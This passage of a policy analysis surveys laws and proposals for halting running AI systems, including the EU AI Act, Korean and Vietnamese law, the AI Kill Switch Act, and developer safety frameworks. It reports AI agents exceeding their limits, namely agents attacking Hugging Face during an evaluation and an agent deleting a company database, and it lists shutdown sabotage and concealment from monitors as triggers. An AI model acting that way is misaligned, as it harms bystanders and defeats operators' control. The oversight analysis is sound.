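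The halt went beyond the order because Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls could narrow a similar halt, but companies would have to collect sensitive information about their users.

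The government and Anthropic also disputed the evidence. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

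Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It restored access after training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, which suggests the weakness was real but does not show that cutting off every user was proportionate. A week before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. The government instead addressed a concern about a model's safeguards with an export control, which was designed to keep technology from foreigners.

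### Binding stop requirements

Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI in a survey dated 4 October 2026. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The share depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and eleven are voluntary standards, principles or company policies that could not bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out the voluntary documents gives seven of 17.

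Only three of the seven laws apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly restrict a service or its use. Under California's law, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but other customers can keep using the system. The table shows the main provisions of those three laws, along with the EU's power over general-purpose models.

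| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a stop, and the deployer's overseer can use it | None specified | The system halts "in a safe state" |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities |
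| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The Commission's discretion | Have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Request an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause not to |
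| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or a state agency | A serious incident | Correct, suspend or recall the system |

In EU law, a provider supplies an AI system and a deployer uses it. Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending, so they probably would not apply to a shop's database agent. They do not yet apply to high-risk systems either, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, so it was not postponed.

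Of the EU provisions, only Article 14 requires a stop to be designed into the system. It does not define a safe state, and no public authority may use the stop. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act but imposes no duty of its own, calls for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is close to a stop the system cannot disable, but Article 14 itself has no such wording.

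Under Article 26(5), the deployer decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, though it may know little about the model. Responsibility can also fall on a company with less control, because a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. The developer must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that this duty is aimed at showing compliance with the Act and that it does not mention stopping the system.

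A provider that ignores a Commission request under Article 93 can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Under Korea's law, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. A company without one might be unable to comply in time. Any central agency can make the request, and the law does not designate a lead agency.

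Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national division of responsibility in the survey. Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, users must report it, and state agencies can order a suspension when necessary. But Article 12 applies only after a serious incident, so it could not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

None of the forty instruments covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that run an agent. None provides for a halt at several of the six sites at once. Perez also found no rule on who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

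### S.B. 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

No AI-specific law in the United States lets a public authority halt a running system. California came close to requiring a shutdown capability with S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the model, its training and any derivatives under their control, to state beforehand when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

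The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further by letting the federal government order a shutdown. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

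Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing the model or moving a service back to an earlier version. The rules would be due within 90 days of the law's passage, and voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due 90 days after that.

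The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

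A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the Secretary would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

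Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Twenty-five days of penalties at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology for the smallest covered company.

It is doubtful that the bill would have helped in the cases that inspired it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the Fable and Mythos withdrawal. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left its boundaries, but the bill's text does not settle this. The Fable case involved a method of bypassing safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of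 incident.

The loss-of-control trigger is much broader because it has no minimum level of harm. It covers a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. A coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions might qualify.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez reported that it had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

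### What developers promise about running models

Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover when the developers will delay a model, and include little about stopping one that is already running. Perez reviewed the versions in force in early October 2026.

| Framework | What it promises | What it provides for a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | To delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about competitors | No specific provision |
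| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | To withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No specific provision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | To halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Containment and restricted permissions, but no shutdown |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 (June 2022) | To explain to overseers how to interrupt a system, and to describe how to roll it back or turn features off | May discontinue a system that proves unfit for its purpose |

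OpenAI has gone beyond its framework in practice, since its 30-minute rule and Control Room both apply to activity already under way. But a company can usually change an internal rule faster than a legislature can change a law, and having a shutdown tool for research does not commit OpenAI to stopping a model that customers are using.

Some companies have made a wider promise by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Each signatory agrees to restrict, withdraw or recall its own model if it judges the model's systemic risks to be unacceptable. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside audits, but has no provision for stopping a system.

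### The case for and against a government-held stop

The main argument for giving governments the power to order a stop is that much of the harm from a runaway system can fall on people who do not control it. Hugging Face, for example, depended on OpenAI to shut down the agents that had attacked it. If a company refused to shut down its system, the people harmed would need a court or a public authority to compel it.

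A clear law could also be fairer than improvised orders, because it could set out the grounds for an order, the evidence required and the right to appeal. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their systems, but weaker evidence of who they think should give the order.

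Governments are often too slow and poorly informed to act first. The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident, and in that time an agent working at the database agent's pace could take 432,000 actions. California and New York require some developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither state's law gives whoever receives the report the power to halt the model.

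Better access to information would help. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving these evaluators employee-level access and the right to publish. Perez notes that the arrangement would rest on contracts, so a government could not rely on it as it could on a legal right to inspect. In Europe, deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. Perez recommends that deployers notify both at once.

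A government could abuse the power to order a stop by shutting down a company that criticised it, or cause harm by acting on weak evidence. If hospitals or banks depend on a model, even a well-meant order could interrupt essential services. A central channel for stop orders would also attract attackers, because one forged order could affect millions of people.

Perez proposes that each emergency order should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless renewed. Affected parties should also get prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for review but sets no expiry date or restart conditions, so an emergency order could become an indefinite ban.

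With such limits, a government power to stop an AI system seems justified as a backstop when a company cannot or will not halt its own system. It cannot replace the operator's ability to stop the system, because even the fastest government order would come too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Whether the law separates recommending from executing

The laws discussed here do not generally require separate components to recommend and carry out an irreversible action. None of the binding provisions identified in Perez's survey contains such a requirement, though the survey is weak evidence on this point because it covered stopping systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes software security guidance, recommends minimal permissions and human approval before consequential actions, but its guidance is voluntary.

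Some rules separate recommendation from action by requiring human judgement in particular decisions. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Some of the policies that Green surveyed also forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm. These rules do not prohibit giving the system the credentials to act by itself.

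Other laws provide for human review only after the decision. From January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to request human review, where commercially reasonable, of certain automated decisions that go against them. This could help someone whose loan application a system has wrongly rejected, but it would not restore data that a system has deleted.

Perez proposes requiring a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a cloud provider would keep deleted data recoverable for a time. The requirement would cover only actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. It would be easier to enforce than a rule about an agent's internal design, because an inspector could check compliance by deleting a database and trying to restore it.
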